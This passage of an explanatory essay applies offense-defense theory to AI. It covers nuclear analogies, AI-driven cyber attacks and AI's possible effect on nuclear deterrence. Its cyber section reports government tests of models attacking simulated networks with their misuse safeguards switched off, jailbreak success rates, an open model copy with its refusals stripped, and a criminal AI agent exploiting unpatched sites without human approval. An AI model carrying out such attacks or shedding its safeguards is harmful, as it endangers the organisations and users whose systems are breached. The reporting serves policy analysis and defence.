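S = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile, and Q the chance that a missile hits its target if nothing stops it. With three interceptors for each missile and P at 0.7, as in the earlier calculation for Nike-Zeus, the defense stops about 97 percent of the missiles. If Q is 1, an attack by 100 missiles then produces about three hits, and an attack by 1,000 produces 27. Garfinkel and Dafoe were writing about missiles fired at a warship, but the arithmetic also shows why growing arsenals made it harder to defend a city.

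Drones are a less certain case. Unlike an interceptor missile, a defensive drone might hover near the target, coordinate with others and attack several enemies in turn. A defender with enough drones might therefore fill the airspace after all.

AI could change the offense-defense balance by making existing activities cheaper to do in large numbers, even if it creates no new weapon. For example, an AI system that searches for software flaws moves both attackers and defenders down the table above. Whether that helps attackers depends on how far down both sides already are, which is an empirical question in computer security.

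### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works often list the same differences between the two technologies, and each difference affects a different part of offense-defense theory.

AI is a general-purpose technology, which weakens the premise that countries can judge one another by what they buy. Jervis noted that a new transportation route alarms a neighbor most if it has no commercial value, because its purpose must then be military. A large data center nearly always has commercial value. Its owner may use it to answer customers' questions, design medicines or plan attacks, and a foreign government can't tell which by looking at the building. For this reason, the scholars Hatz reviewed tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, though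 they see a danger of one in military applications.

AI has many offense-defense balances at once. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) points out that a single system may favor offense in one field and defense in another. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can help researchers find new treatments, but it might also help someone design a harmful biological agent.

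Jervis's reversal of the labels "offensive" and "defensive" also does not automatically apply to AI. He classed protecting people as offensive because each superpower's safety depended on its ability to kill the other's citizens. No country's safety depends in the same way on being able to break into foreign hospitals' computers, so an AI system that repairs hospital software is defensive in the ordinary sense. However, an AI system that found hidden missile submarines would be offensive in Jervis's sense, whatever its owner intended.

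AI also spreads by copying, which makes cost a less reliable measure of strength. In the 1960s, each additional missile cost the Soviet Union millions of dollars. A trained AI model is expensive to produce, but another copy costs almost nothing apart from the computing power to run it. The cost of developing a model is therefore a poor guide to the cost of an attack with it.

Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who concluded from Soviet espionage against the Manhattan Project that even very tight security would leave rival AI developers close behind. But the Soviet Union still had to make plutonium after its spies obtained the bomb's design, whereas a thief who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers set during training, has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

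Copying also weakens the premise that the contest is between two known states. Corsi and colleagues therefore replace the pair of states with society as a whole, which anyone with access to a model might harm or protect. They list six factors that influence which use spreads:

- what the system can do;
- who can use it, and under what controls;
- how easily someone can modify it;
- how its developer releases it and how it spreads;
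- what safeguards exist;
- the social and technical setting.

Only the first of these is like the explosive power of a bomb. The others depend heavily on decisions by developers, users and governments. For example, OpenAI at first restricted GPT-4 to approved developers, while the developers of another language model, BLOOM, let anyone download its weights. An open release can help attackers and defenders equally only if both can use it, and Corsi and colleagues note that people with little expertise or poor internet access may be unable to.

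They think offense often has a natural advantage in AI, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. The zero-day model suggests this advantage need not last if defenders can eventually cover nearly all the weak points. It may last longer against disinformation, because defenders have no fixed list of flaws to repair.

Companies build most advanced AI, which weakens the premise that a government chooses its country's posture. Companies such as Bell and IBM also built American air and missile defenses, but the government was the only customer for those systems, so Nike-Zeus did not enter production when Eisenhower decided against it. An AI company can sell to millions of customers and may release a system for commercial reasons. A government that promises restraint must be able to impose it on its own companies. A rival government may also mistake a company's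 product launch for a national strategy.

AI developers also compete commercially. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the security dilemma with features of a patent race, such as uncertainty about who will succeed and a reward for finishing first. In this model, spending more on safety can increase the risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. The model also finds that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, whereas rough equality often seemed to be stabilizing between nuclear powers.

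Finally, AI progress is hard to observe, which weakens the premise that a country will have warning in time to respond. Satellites could photograph the radars that the 1972 ABM Treaty restricted, but an AI developer can improve a model without changing anything a satellite could see.

Several writers in the review therefore propose monitoring chips. Advanced chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, and Baker, one of these writers, argues that inspecting them could make verification no harder than what nuclear treaties have handled successfully. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. The number of chips is also a poor measure of how well their owner uses them. The superpowers had a similar problem when they limited missile launchers in 1972 but kept adding warheads to each missile.

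### What a poor analogy can teach

Hatz accepts these differences but argues that critics who cite them overlook how the nuclear comparison is useful. Nuclear policies can rarely be applied directly to AI, but concepts such as deterrence and stability can help describe how the new situation differs. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal in which states threaten to sabotage one another's bids for AI dominance, takes its name and logic from mutual assured destruction.

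The nuclear comparison can also be useful where it fails. Many people have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material around the world. Critics answer that inspectors can weigh uranium but can't easily track software that changes quickly and exists in many copies. The agency's methods work because nuclear material is physical and can be measured, which suggests that AI inspectors would also need something physical to count. Proposals to monitor chips follow the same reasoning.

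The Baruch Plan of 1946 was an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. According to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz discusses, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty did better because by then the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. They infer that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will not look fair to that country's rivals.

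Hatz adds that the early nuclear proposals make it easier to discuss similarly radical ideas for AI, such as an international monopoly over key resources. This is a weaker benefit, because the fact that statesmen once took a proposal seriously is no evidence that it would have worked.

Her review shows that the comparison can be useful, but not how often it misleads. She included only works that examined a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI. A study that found nothing useful in the comparison, and therefore recommended nothing, would not have been among the 43.

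## Does AI help attackers or defenders more in computer security?

An attacker needs only one usable software flaw to break into a company's computers. The software's maker can protect every user from that flaw, but only after finding it, writing a fix, and getting the fix onto users' machines. AI that is good at finding flaws speeds up the search for both sides. Which side gains more depends on the steps that follow, and several cases from 2026 suggest that AI has sped up the attacker's steps more.

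### From discovery to installation

Suppose a defender's AI system finds a flaw on day 0 in a program that runs on a million computers. Programmers write and test a repair and publish it on day 20. Each week after that, half of the computers that still have the flaw install the repair.

An attacker who found the same flaw independently on day 10 can attack any of the million computers for ten days, and a shrinking number for weeks afterward. An attacker who knew nothing about the flaw can learn of it on day 20, because the lines of code that changed tend to point to it, as Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains. The number of computers still exposed when this second attacker is ready is

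E = N × 0.5^(t/h)

where N is the number of computers, t the time between the published repair and a working attack, and h the time in which half of the remaining computers install the repair.

| Days from repair to working attack | Computers exposed if half install each week | Computers exposed if half install each day |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 62,500 | Almost none |
| 7 | 500,000 | 7,800 |
| 1 | 906,000 | 500,000 |

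If AI cuts the attacker's work from 28 days to one, the number of exposed computers rises from 62,500 to 906,000. Finding flaws faster does not help the defender in this case, because the attacker starts work when the repair comes out. The number would return to 62,500 only if half of the remaining computers installed the repair every six hours. AI helps defenders most when they use it to fix flaws before releasing a program, because users then have no repair to install for those flaws.

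### Tests of attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, has tested AI models on computer attacks since 2023. In one series of tests, AISI measures each task by how long a human expert would need to complete it, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. By this measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

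AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate of about sixfold a year. AISI's earlier estimate, from November 2025, was a doubling every eight months, or less than threefold a year. Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted.

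The direction of this trend is more certain than its current speed. The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. But only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI timed few people on those six. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could no longer measure its limit.

AISI also has models attack simulated company networks from start to finish. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers, and attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos version also completed a simulated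 attack on an industrial control system, which no model had done before.

These networks were easy targets in some respects because AISI had built weaknesses into them, the models started with access, and nobody was defending them or responding to alarms. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI also reports that models got further the more money was spent on computing power, with no sign of leveling off.

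AISI then built a harder network, called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months on the network and expected it to last much longer than it did. AISI announced the results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

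| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the limits of this test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Protective software was running on the network, but no security staff or AI system responded to the attack, and AISI had turned off one Windows protection for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they had no passwords. Real networks may be harder to attack because people monitor them, or easier because they include old, forgotten machines.

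Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI could evade a capable security team or reliably break into any well-protected organization. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

An outside test of GPT-6 Astra supports both parts of this judgment. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model succeeded in all of its exercises in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting flaws. The model scored 52 percent on evasion, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The models were improving quickly at breaking into systems, but apparently not at avoiding detection.

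Tests of attack alone can't measure the offense-defense balance. Zero Energy showed that an attacker could find a way into such a network for $168. The network's owner could have found the same way in for the same price and closed it, but nobody in the test repaired anything. To measure the balance, a researcher would have to give defenders the model first, allow a realistic time for repairs, and then count the attacks that still succeeded. The Nike-Zeus tests at Kwajalein had the opposite fault, because the missiles the crews shot down did little to get past the defense. AISI has said it is adding active defenses to its simulated networks.

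### Repairs and break-ins in 2026

Mozilla publishes changes to the code of its Firefox browser, including security fixes, before it sends users the finished update. Epoch AI, a research organization, ran a controlled experiment on this delay, described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). It gave the public changes to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. For about $1,000 in computing costs, the model produced an attack that could read the files of anyone who opened a certain web page.

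The attack worked on all six Firefox releases that the researchers tried, and the model needed 12 to 48 hours for each, according to a Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). In the example of the million computers, the attack would have been ready before there was an update to install, so every computer would have been exposed however quickly its owner accepted updates. But the same approach failed against Google's Chrome browser after the researchers had spent about $100,000. A better model might still succeed, but the failure suggests that attacking one product can cost at least a hundred times as much as attacking another that does the same job.

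Criminals were using AI in a similar way outside the laboratory. In November 2026, Google reported finding an AI system on a server its operator had left open to the internet. The system compared website software before and after fixes, wrote attacks, and launched them without human approval at sites that had not yet updated. Google said it had not seen attackers do this before. In March, its incident-response unit, Mandiant, had written that it did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

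*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack at the end of August on print-management software used by schools and offices. One person used a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to exploit two flaws that had become public four days earlier. The first break-in came less than four hours after the agents started work. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools. Ezra and Zhang wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in computer security, but the victim count is GreyNoise's. If half of the users who are still exposed install a fix each week, about two-thirds of all users remain exposed after four days.

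Defenders sometimes find a flaw first and still have trouble protecting users in time. In August, researchers working with new models from Google and OpenAI found a way to exploit a type of flaw in PHP, a programming language that about 70 percent of websites use. Experts had known about this type of flaw for decades but thought it too difficult to exploit. The fixes came out about two months later, but news of the flaws had already leaked. Ezra and Zhang report that attacks reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix did. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the repair process slow and manual, according to Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026).

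The number of such repairs is growing fast. Mother Jones, citing an Epoch AI graph, reports that some of the largest technology companies and open-source projects now disclose about 600 critical flaws in a typical month, compared with a couple of dozen a few years ago. The increase is encouraging because it suggests defenders are finding more flaws, but the figures don't measure how many repairs reached users before an attacker did.

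These cases can't be used to calculate a ratio of attackers' successes to defenders', because a break-in at 200 schools makes the news, but a school that avoids one because its software updated overnight probably never finds out. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments for an attacker's advantage, such as being able to choose targets and timing, and nine for a defender's, such as being able to design and monitor their own networks. It concludes that there is no single answer to which side AI would help.

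Evidence from 2026 suggests that the answer depends on the defender. A cheap model was enough to break into schools that were a few days late with an update, while $100,000 was not enough to break into Chrome. AI has probably helped attackers more than defenders when the target is slow to install updates. For well-defended organizations, there is too little evidence to tell, because the most striking attack tests left out the people who would have responded to a real attack.

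### Letting defenders go first

If the advantage goes to whoever finds a flaw first, a government or an AI company could try to make sure that defenders find it first. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general principle differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. The principle applies even if a dangerous technology will eventually be developed. For example, a vaccine does far more good if it arrives a year before a new disease than if it arrives a year after.

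Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related idea called "d/acc" in a 2023 essay. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. Like Bostrom, Buterin wants protective technology to advance faster than dangerous technology. But he also worries about letting any central authority decide who may use a technology, so he favors protective tools that anyone can have. Software mathematically proven to lack a certain kind of flaw is a good example, because it protects all its users and gives attackers little they can use.

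Both ideas are harder to apply to an AI model that finds flaws than to a vaccine. Attackers and defenders would use the same model, so nobody can develop the defender's version before the attacker's, but the developer can control who gets to use it first.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why such a head start should exist. Better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to train a model to any given standard. Training one kind of image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the same improvements let the biggest spenders train better models than before, so they tend to reach a dangerous capability before others do. They can then use their models to find flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where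 attackers may have a large advantage. A developer that publishes its model's weights also gives up the head start at once.

In April 2026, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit serious software flaws by itself. Anthropic instead gave selected companies and government agencies access through Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defenses. OpenAI set up Daybreak, a program for defenders.

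OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations in September and planned to offer it to paying customers within days. OpenAI had classified the model's computer security skills as "Critical", the highest level in its safety policy. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The version for ordinary customers is supposed to refuse requests for such attacks, while Daybreak is meant to give approved defenders fewer restrictions.

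These releases follow Bostrom's principle, since defenders get the most capable version first. They fit Buterin's less well, because a company decides who counts as a defender.

The restrictions can also be bypassed. In OpenAI's own tests, 8.5 percent of attempts to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with attacks succeeded, down from 41 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance, an attacker would still have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries, although OpenAI also monitors accounts and may notice someone who keeps trying. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from September 2026, notes that most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models, which their developers run and can monitor.

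### How long does a head start last?

Defenders' head start ends at the latest when an open-weight model of similar ability appears, because its users can remove the safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated this delay by finding earlier closed models that performed about as well as two leading open ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made a similar comparison in October using an index of several tests.

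| Source of the estimate | Open-weight models | Months behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's internal tests | Models released from January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| NCSC, December 2026, citing AISI | Open-weight models in general | 4–6 |

The July estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind the best closed models and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. On the simulated network "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for computer attacks, so DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on this test.

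A new open model can also change the gap between open and closed models within weeks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out in July, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the best closed models. But TechInformed reported that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

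Whether the four to seven months estimated by AISI is long enough depends on how quickly defenders can repair flaws and users install the repairs. Suppose defenders need two months to find the serious flaws in a widely used program and two months to repair them, and that half of the remaining users install the repairs each month. With a head start of four months, all users are still exposed when the open model arrives. With six months, a quarter are still exposed, and with seven, an eighth.

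AISI measured the delay between public releases, so defenders who get a model before its release, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's partners did, have more time than that. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. If the delay is four to six months from Astra's release in September 2026, they would arrive between January and March 2027.

Some people think the head start is already running out. In September, the programmer jyn pointed out in *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (2026) that a smaller version of GLM 5.3 runs on equipment costing $5,000 to $15,000, and that another group had already published a copy with its refusals removed. This shows how quickly people can remove safeguards from an open model, but it doesn't show that the model is as capable as Mythos Preview.

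A head start also helps defenders less against flaws that are already public. GLM 5.3 was months behind the best closed models, but it could still attack Firefox because Mozilla's patches revealed where the flaws were. Access to a better model gives defenders time to search for unknown flaws. Once they publish the patches, attackers can use weaker models to exploit the flaws, and how quickly people install the patches matters more than who has the best model.

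### Slow repairs and small defenders

The weakest part of a defender-first policy is therefore getting fixes installed. The NCSC now advises organizations to repair flaws "within hours, not days", and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't update. Following this advice is expensive for a hospital with old equipment, and updating quickly has its own risks. In July 2024, a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Brockman suggested that governments might have to repair flaws on other people's servers themselves. That could protect owners who never install updates, but they would have to let officials change their systems.

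Another objection is that restricted access leaves out small organizations. Corsi and colleagues note that restricting an AI system limits its use for defense as well as for attack. A school district is unlikely to be among an AI company's first partners, although schools made up half of the victims in the August attack. Open-weight models could help, because an organization can run them without sending details of its network to another company, and some are very cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

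But a school without security staff would have trouble acting on a list of flaws, whichever model produced it. For software that many organizations share, the school gains more if the software's maker gets early access to the model, repairs the flaws and installs the repairs automatically. The restricted programs are therefore easier to justify than the objection implies, as long as they include the companies that make small organizations' software. They help less with flaws in a school's own website or network setup, because no outside company is responsible for repairing those.

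The last objection is that defensive work teaches attackers, as Project Defender's measurements helped the designers of offensive missiles. A published repair can reveal a flaw, and sometimes a hint is enough to find one. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public repair was available, when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about. Open-source projects often tell only a few trusted people about a flaw until the repair is ready, which works badly if a rumor is enough to rediscover it.

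Software makers can reduce this risk without giving up the search for flaws. The recommendations from the Firefox experiment are to shorten the time between publishing a repair and delivering it, and to avoid publishing several repairs at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Epoch AI also reported the flaw it had found to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, two days before the study came out. Information from a repair becomes less useful to an attacker as users install the repair, whereas measurements of a warhead stay useful as long as the warhead is in service.

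## Could AI-built defenses undo nuclear deterrence?

Software repairs protect people without weakening any country's deterrent. A working missile shield over the United States would also protect people, but it would stop Russian and Chinese retaliation. In the 1960s, McNamara expected the Soviet Union to offset any such shield by adding missiles, whatever the price. Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a country far behind in AI might no longer be able to afford enough missiles to do this.

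### The price of disarming a rival

Pimpale is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. He thinks nuclear powers can still retaliate because disarming them is too expensive, not because it is physically impossible. An attacker would have to find the other side's submarines and mobile launchers, destroy its silos in time, and intercept any missiles that survived. He writes that AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then buy satellites, underwater drones and interceptors in numbers that no country can afford today, while its rival still paid the old prices.

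He explains the effect with the cost-exchange ratio. Here the defender is the country that struck first and wants to stop the retaliation. If its rival can add a missile for $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the ratio is 10. If AI lowers the interceptor's price to $100,000, the ratio falls to 0.1, and the rival must spend $10 to make the defender spend $1.

The prices are illustrative, but the example assumes a hundredfold reduction in the interceptor's price, from $10 million to $100,000, which is more than Pimpale predicts. A tenfold reduction would give a $1 million interceptor and a ratio of 1, which favors neither side. The example also assumes one interceptor for each missile. If the missile carries ten convincing decoys that cost almost nothing, the defender needs 11 of the $100,000 interceptors, and the ratio rises to 1.1.

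Interceptors in orbit are even less efficient because most of them are over the wrong part of the world when a missile takes off, as with the BAMBI satellites of the 1960s. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile soon after launch. At $100,000 each, they would cost $160 million, or 160 times as much as the $1 million missile. Each additional missile launched at the same time from the same area would require roughly another 1,600 interceptors.

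Pimpale could answer that the shield only has to stop the missiles that a first strike missed. Pimpale's longer analysis, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, describes a hypothetical shield with thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. It estimates that the orbital interceptors could stop about 60 North Korean missiles launched together, but fewer if the missiles were modern ones whose engines finish burning sooner. This would be a poor defense against a full Russian attack, but it might be enough against a few surviving missiles.

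The United States is far from having such a shield. Pimpale gives each of the country's 44 long-range interceptors a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If failures are independent, four interceptors would stop a single warhead about 96 percent of the time, but all 44, fired at 11 warheads with four at each, would have only about a 63 percent chance of stopping all 11.

### Design labor and everything else

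To estimate how much AI could save, Pimpale examined the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and work such as finance, contracts and legal compliance took another 21 to 22 percent. He regards most of this as intellectual labor that AI could do. The remaining 31 to 51 percent paid for making and launching the products, including engineering, materials, purchased parts and the work of welders and technicians.

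If AI did all the research and office work for free, the two companies would still have to pay that 31 to 51 percent, so their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. More generally, the new price of a product is

C = C₀ × (1 − s + s/k)

where C₀ is the old price, s the share of it that AI can reduce, and k the factor by which AI reduces that share. The table applies this to a $10 million interceptor.

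| Share of the price that AI can reduce | New price if that share becomes ten times cheaper | New price if that share becomes free | Ratio against a $1 million missile if that share becomes free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.5 million | $5 million | 5 |
| 70% | $3.7 million | $3 million | 3 |
| 90% | $1.9 million | $1 million | 1 |
| 99% | $1.1 million | $100,000 | 0.1 |

Pimpale's example therefore requires AI to cut the price by 99 percent. He thinks AI can reduce a larger share of the price than the companies' accounts suggest, for two reasons. First, the price of purchased parts includes their makers' design work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine its orientation, can cost more than $100,000, although its camera, housing and electronics may cost only a few thousand. Second, military suppliers pay extra for paperwork and for staff with security clearances.

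Both reasons are plausible, but part of a star tracker's price covers testing. AI can plan a vibration test and interpret the results, but someone still has to run the test on the physical device. In his longer analysis, Pimpale concedes that even an infinitely capable AI would stop speeding up a project once people could not run experiments fast enough. Even if AI had designed the Nike-X interceptors in a day, engineers would still have had to fly most of the 100 or so tests they had planned.

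Design also accounts for less of the price as production grows. For example, a $5 billion interceptor design would add $50 million to the cost of each interceptor if the government bought 100, but only $50,000 if it bought 100,000. Using AI to cut design costs would therefore save the largest share on small orders, while a shield in space needs enormous ones. AI might also find a design that is easier to manufacture, but materials, assembly and testing would still make up most of the price of a large order.

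The lead in AI would also have to last throughout this work. Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead before it could disarm its rival. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If it stayed that short, China would have equally good AI long before the United States finished building. His argument therefore depends on the lead growing, which he thinks may happen once governments treat AI research as secret, and because better AI speeds up AI research.

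### One submarine is enough

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think AI is unlikely to end deterrence. In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, they accepted that AI could help to find submarines and mobile launchers, but argued that an attacker would have to destroy all of a country's nuclear forces at nearly the same time. Missing even one submarine could leave that country with as many as 200 warheads.

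Suppose ten submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying all ten is only 60 percent. To be 99 percent sure of that, it needs a 99.9 percent chance against each. The outcomes would probably be linked, because the attacker would use the same sensors everywhere. This raises the chance of destroying all ten, but a single countermeasure that the attacker hasn't noticed could also save several submarines.

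A missile shield could make up for some misses. If one surviving submarine fired 200 warheads and the shield stopped 95 percent of them, ten would get through. Even a shield that stopped 99 percent would let two through.

Whether an attacker would accept such losses is a political question. According to Winter-Levy, most deterrence scholars think that destroying 90 percent of an enemy's arsenal would achieve little, because the rest could still devastate the attacker. But American policy has long aimed at damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Pimpale's argument is stronger if damage limitation is worthwhile, because the attacker's systems then do not have to work perfectly.

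The attacker could not rehearse the strike, either. The Nike-Zeus crews could fire at a real missile, but nobody can practice destroying every submarine a rival has. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to trust that the system had identified every decoy, and launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons on that basis.

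The threatened country could respond without matching the attacker's AI. It could put netting over roads, build dummy launchers, drive the real ones faster, or play recordings of submarine noise underwater. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Killing a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter that may instruct the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed.

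*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, extends this reasoning to superintelligence. It gives the difficulty of overcoming nuclear weapons as one reason to doubt that one country could dominate the rest. Governments can keep their nuclear command systems off outside networks, and more speculative ways of disabling an arsenal would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. Delaney also thinks AI progress will probably be slow enough for a rival to notice and respond, though a jump could catch it by surprise.

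Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that their conclusion could change if AI improved faster than the threatened country adapted, because that country's forces could be vulnerable for a time. Something similar happened from the 1960s to the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, so the US Navy was unusually good at tracking them, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

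A rival would notice 100,000 interceptors going into orbit, but might not notice if AI became much better at interpreting data that American satellites already collect. The hardest advance to counter may therefore be one that requires little construction, and Pimpale's argument about the cost of hardware does not cover such an advance well.

### If deterrence holds, and if it fails

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib, considers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) could disable nuclear arsenals and what would follow in either case. AGI here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether it could disable the arsenals, because the weapons are simple, scattered and not connected to a network, but the systems that transmit launch orders may be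 easier to attack.

Goldstein and Salib argue that if deterrence survives, the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world but would still gain a great deal, because nuclear threats are believable only when a country's vital interests are at stake. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. A country with far better AI might win one regional war after another while avoiding attacks on the territory of nuclear powers. They think that if the United States lost the race, it could still defend its own territory but might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

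Goldstein and Salib expect countries to take dangerous steps to save deterrence if AGI threatens it. A government might allow more officers to order a nuclear launch, or build a system that retaliates automatically. A desperate government might threaten to ruin the world's climate by exploding a hidden stockpile on its own soil, where no missile shield could stop it. They conclude that the world would be in grave danger whichever country won the race to AGI.

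AI might also produce an outcome between these two cases, weakening one country's deterrent and leaving another's intact. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that nuclear weapons mainly give a country time to find better ways of protecting them. China could use the time well because it has its own AI industry. Russia has a larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the same delay might help it less. Countries with small arsenals would be in the weakest position. The essay also points out that bombers, torpedoes and smuggled weapons could get around even a perfect defense against missiles.

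### Golden Dome

The United States is already trying to build a national missile shield. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a defense, later named Golden Dome, against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. The design adds ground-based interceptors, sensors and command systems, along with satellites that could detect, track and possibly intercept missiles, according to CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*. Today each air defense unit has its own sensor, interceptors and controls. Under Golden Dome, commanders could combine any sensor with the best-placed interceptor, according to an Army general quoted in Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026).

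The first stage is much more modest than what the order calls for. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, said in September 2026 that this stage would use mostly existing equipment to deter a limited attack by a country such as North Korea and a "decapitation" strike on American leaders. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* dates this stage to 2028. A second stage, planned for 2035, would add technology that isn't ready yet, such as directed-energy weapons.

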